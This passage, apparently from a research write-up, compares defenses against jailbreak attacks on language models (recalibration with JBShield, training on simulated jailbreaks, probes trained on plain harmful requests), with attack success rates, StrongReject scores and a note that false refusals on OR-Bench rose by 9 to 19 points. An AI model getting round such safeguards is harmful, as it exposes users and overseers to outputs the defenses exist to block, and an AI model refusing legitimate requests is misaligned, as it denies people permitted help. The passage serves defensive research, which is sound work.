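| Recalibrate on a few examples | about 30 for JBShield | JBShield's mean ASR fell from 61% to about 3% on attacks it was calibrated on | Little is known about protection before the examples arrive |
| Train on simulated jailbreaks | none | Mean StrongReject scores of 4 to 5 on six attacks, against 15 to 60 without a defense | False refusals on OR-Bench rose by 9 to 19 points, and ciphers are untested |
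| Train only on plain harmful requests | none | Doda's probes caught 64% to 87% of requests in jailbreak templates | Requests that the probe misses get no steering |

Recalibration is the most reliable choice once someone has identified the attack, because it can update both the trigger and the correction. But the gain is narrow, since each attack added to AlphaSteer's training set after the first did little to improve its defense against other attacks.

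Simulated training is the only one of the three approaches with good published results for both detecting and blocking attacks from families absent from training. A developer could use it as the standing defense and recalibrate when a new attack gets through. Before recalibrating, the developer could steer on every prompt of the new attack to check whether the existing correction is adequate or also needs the new examples.
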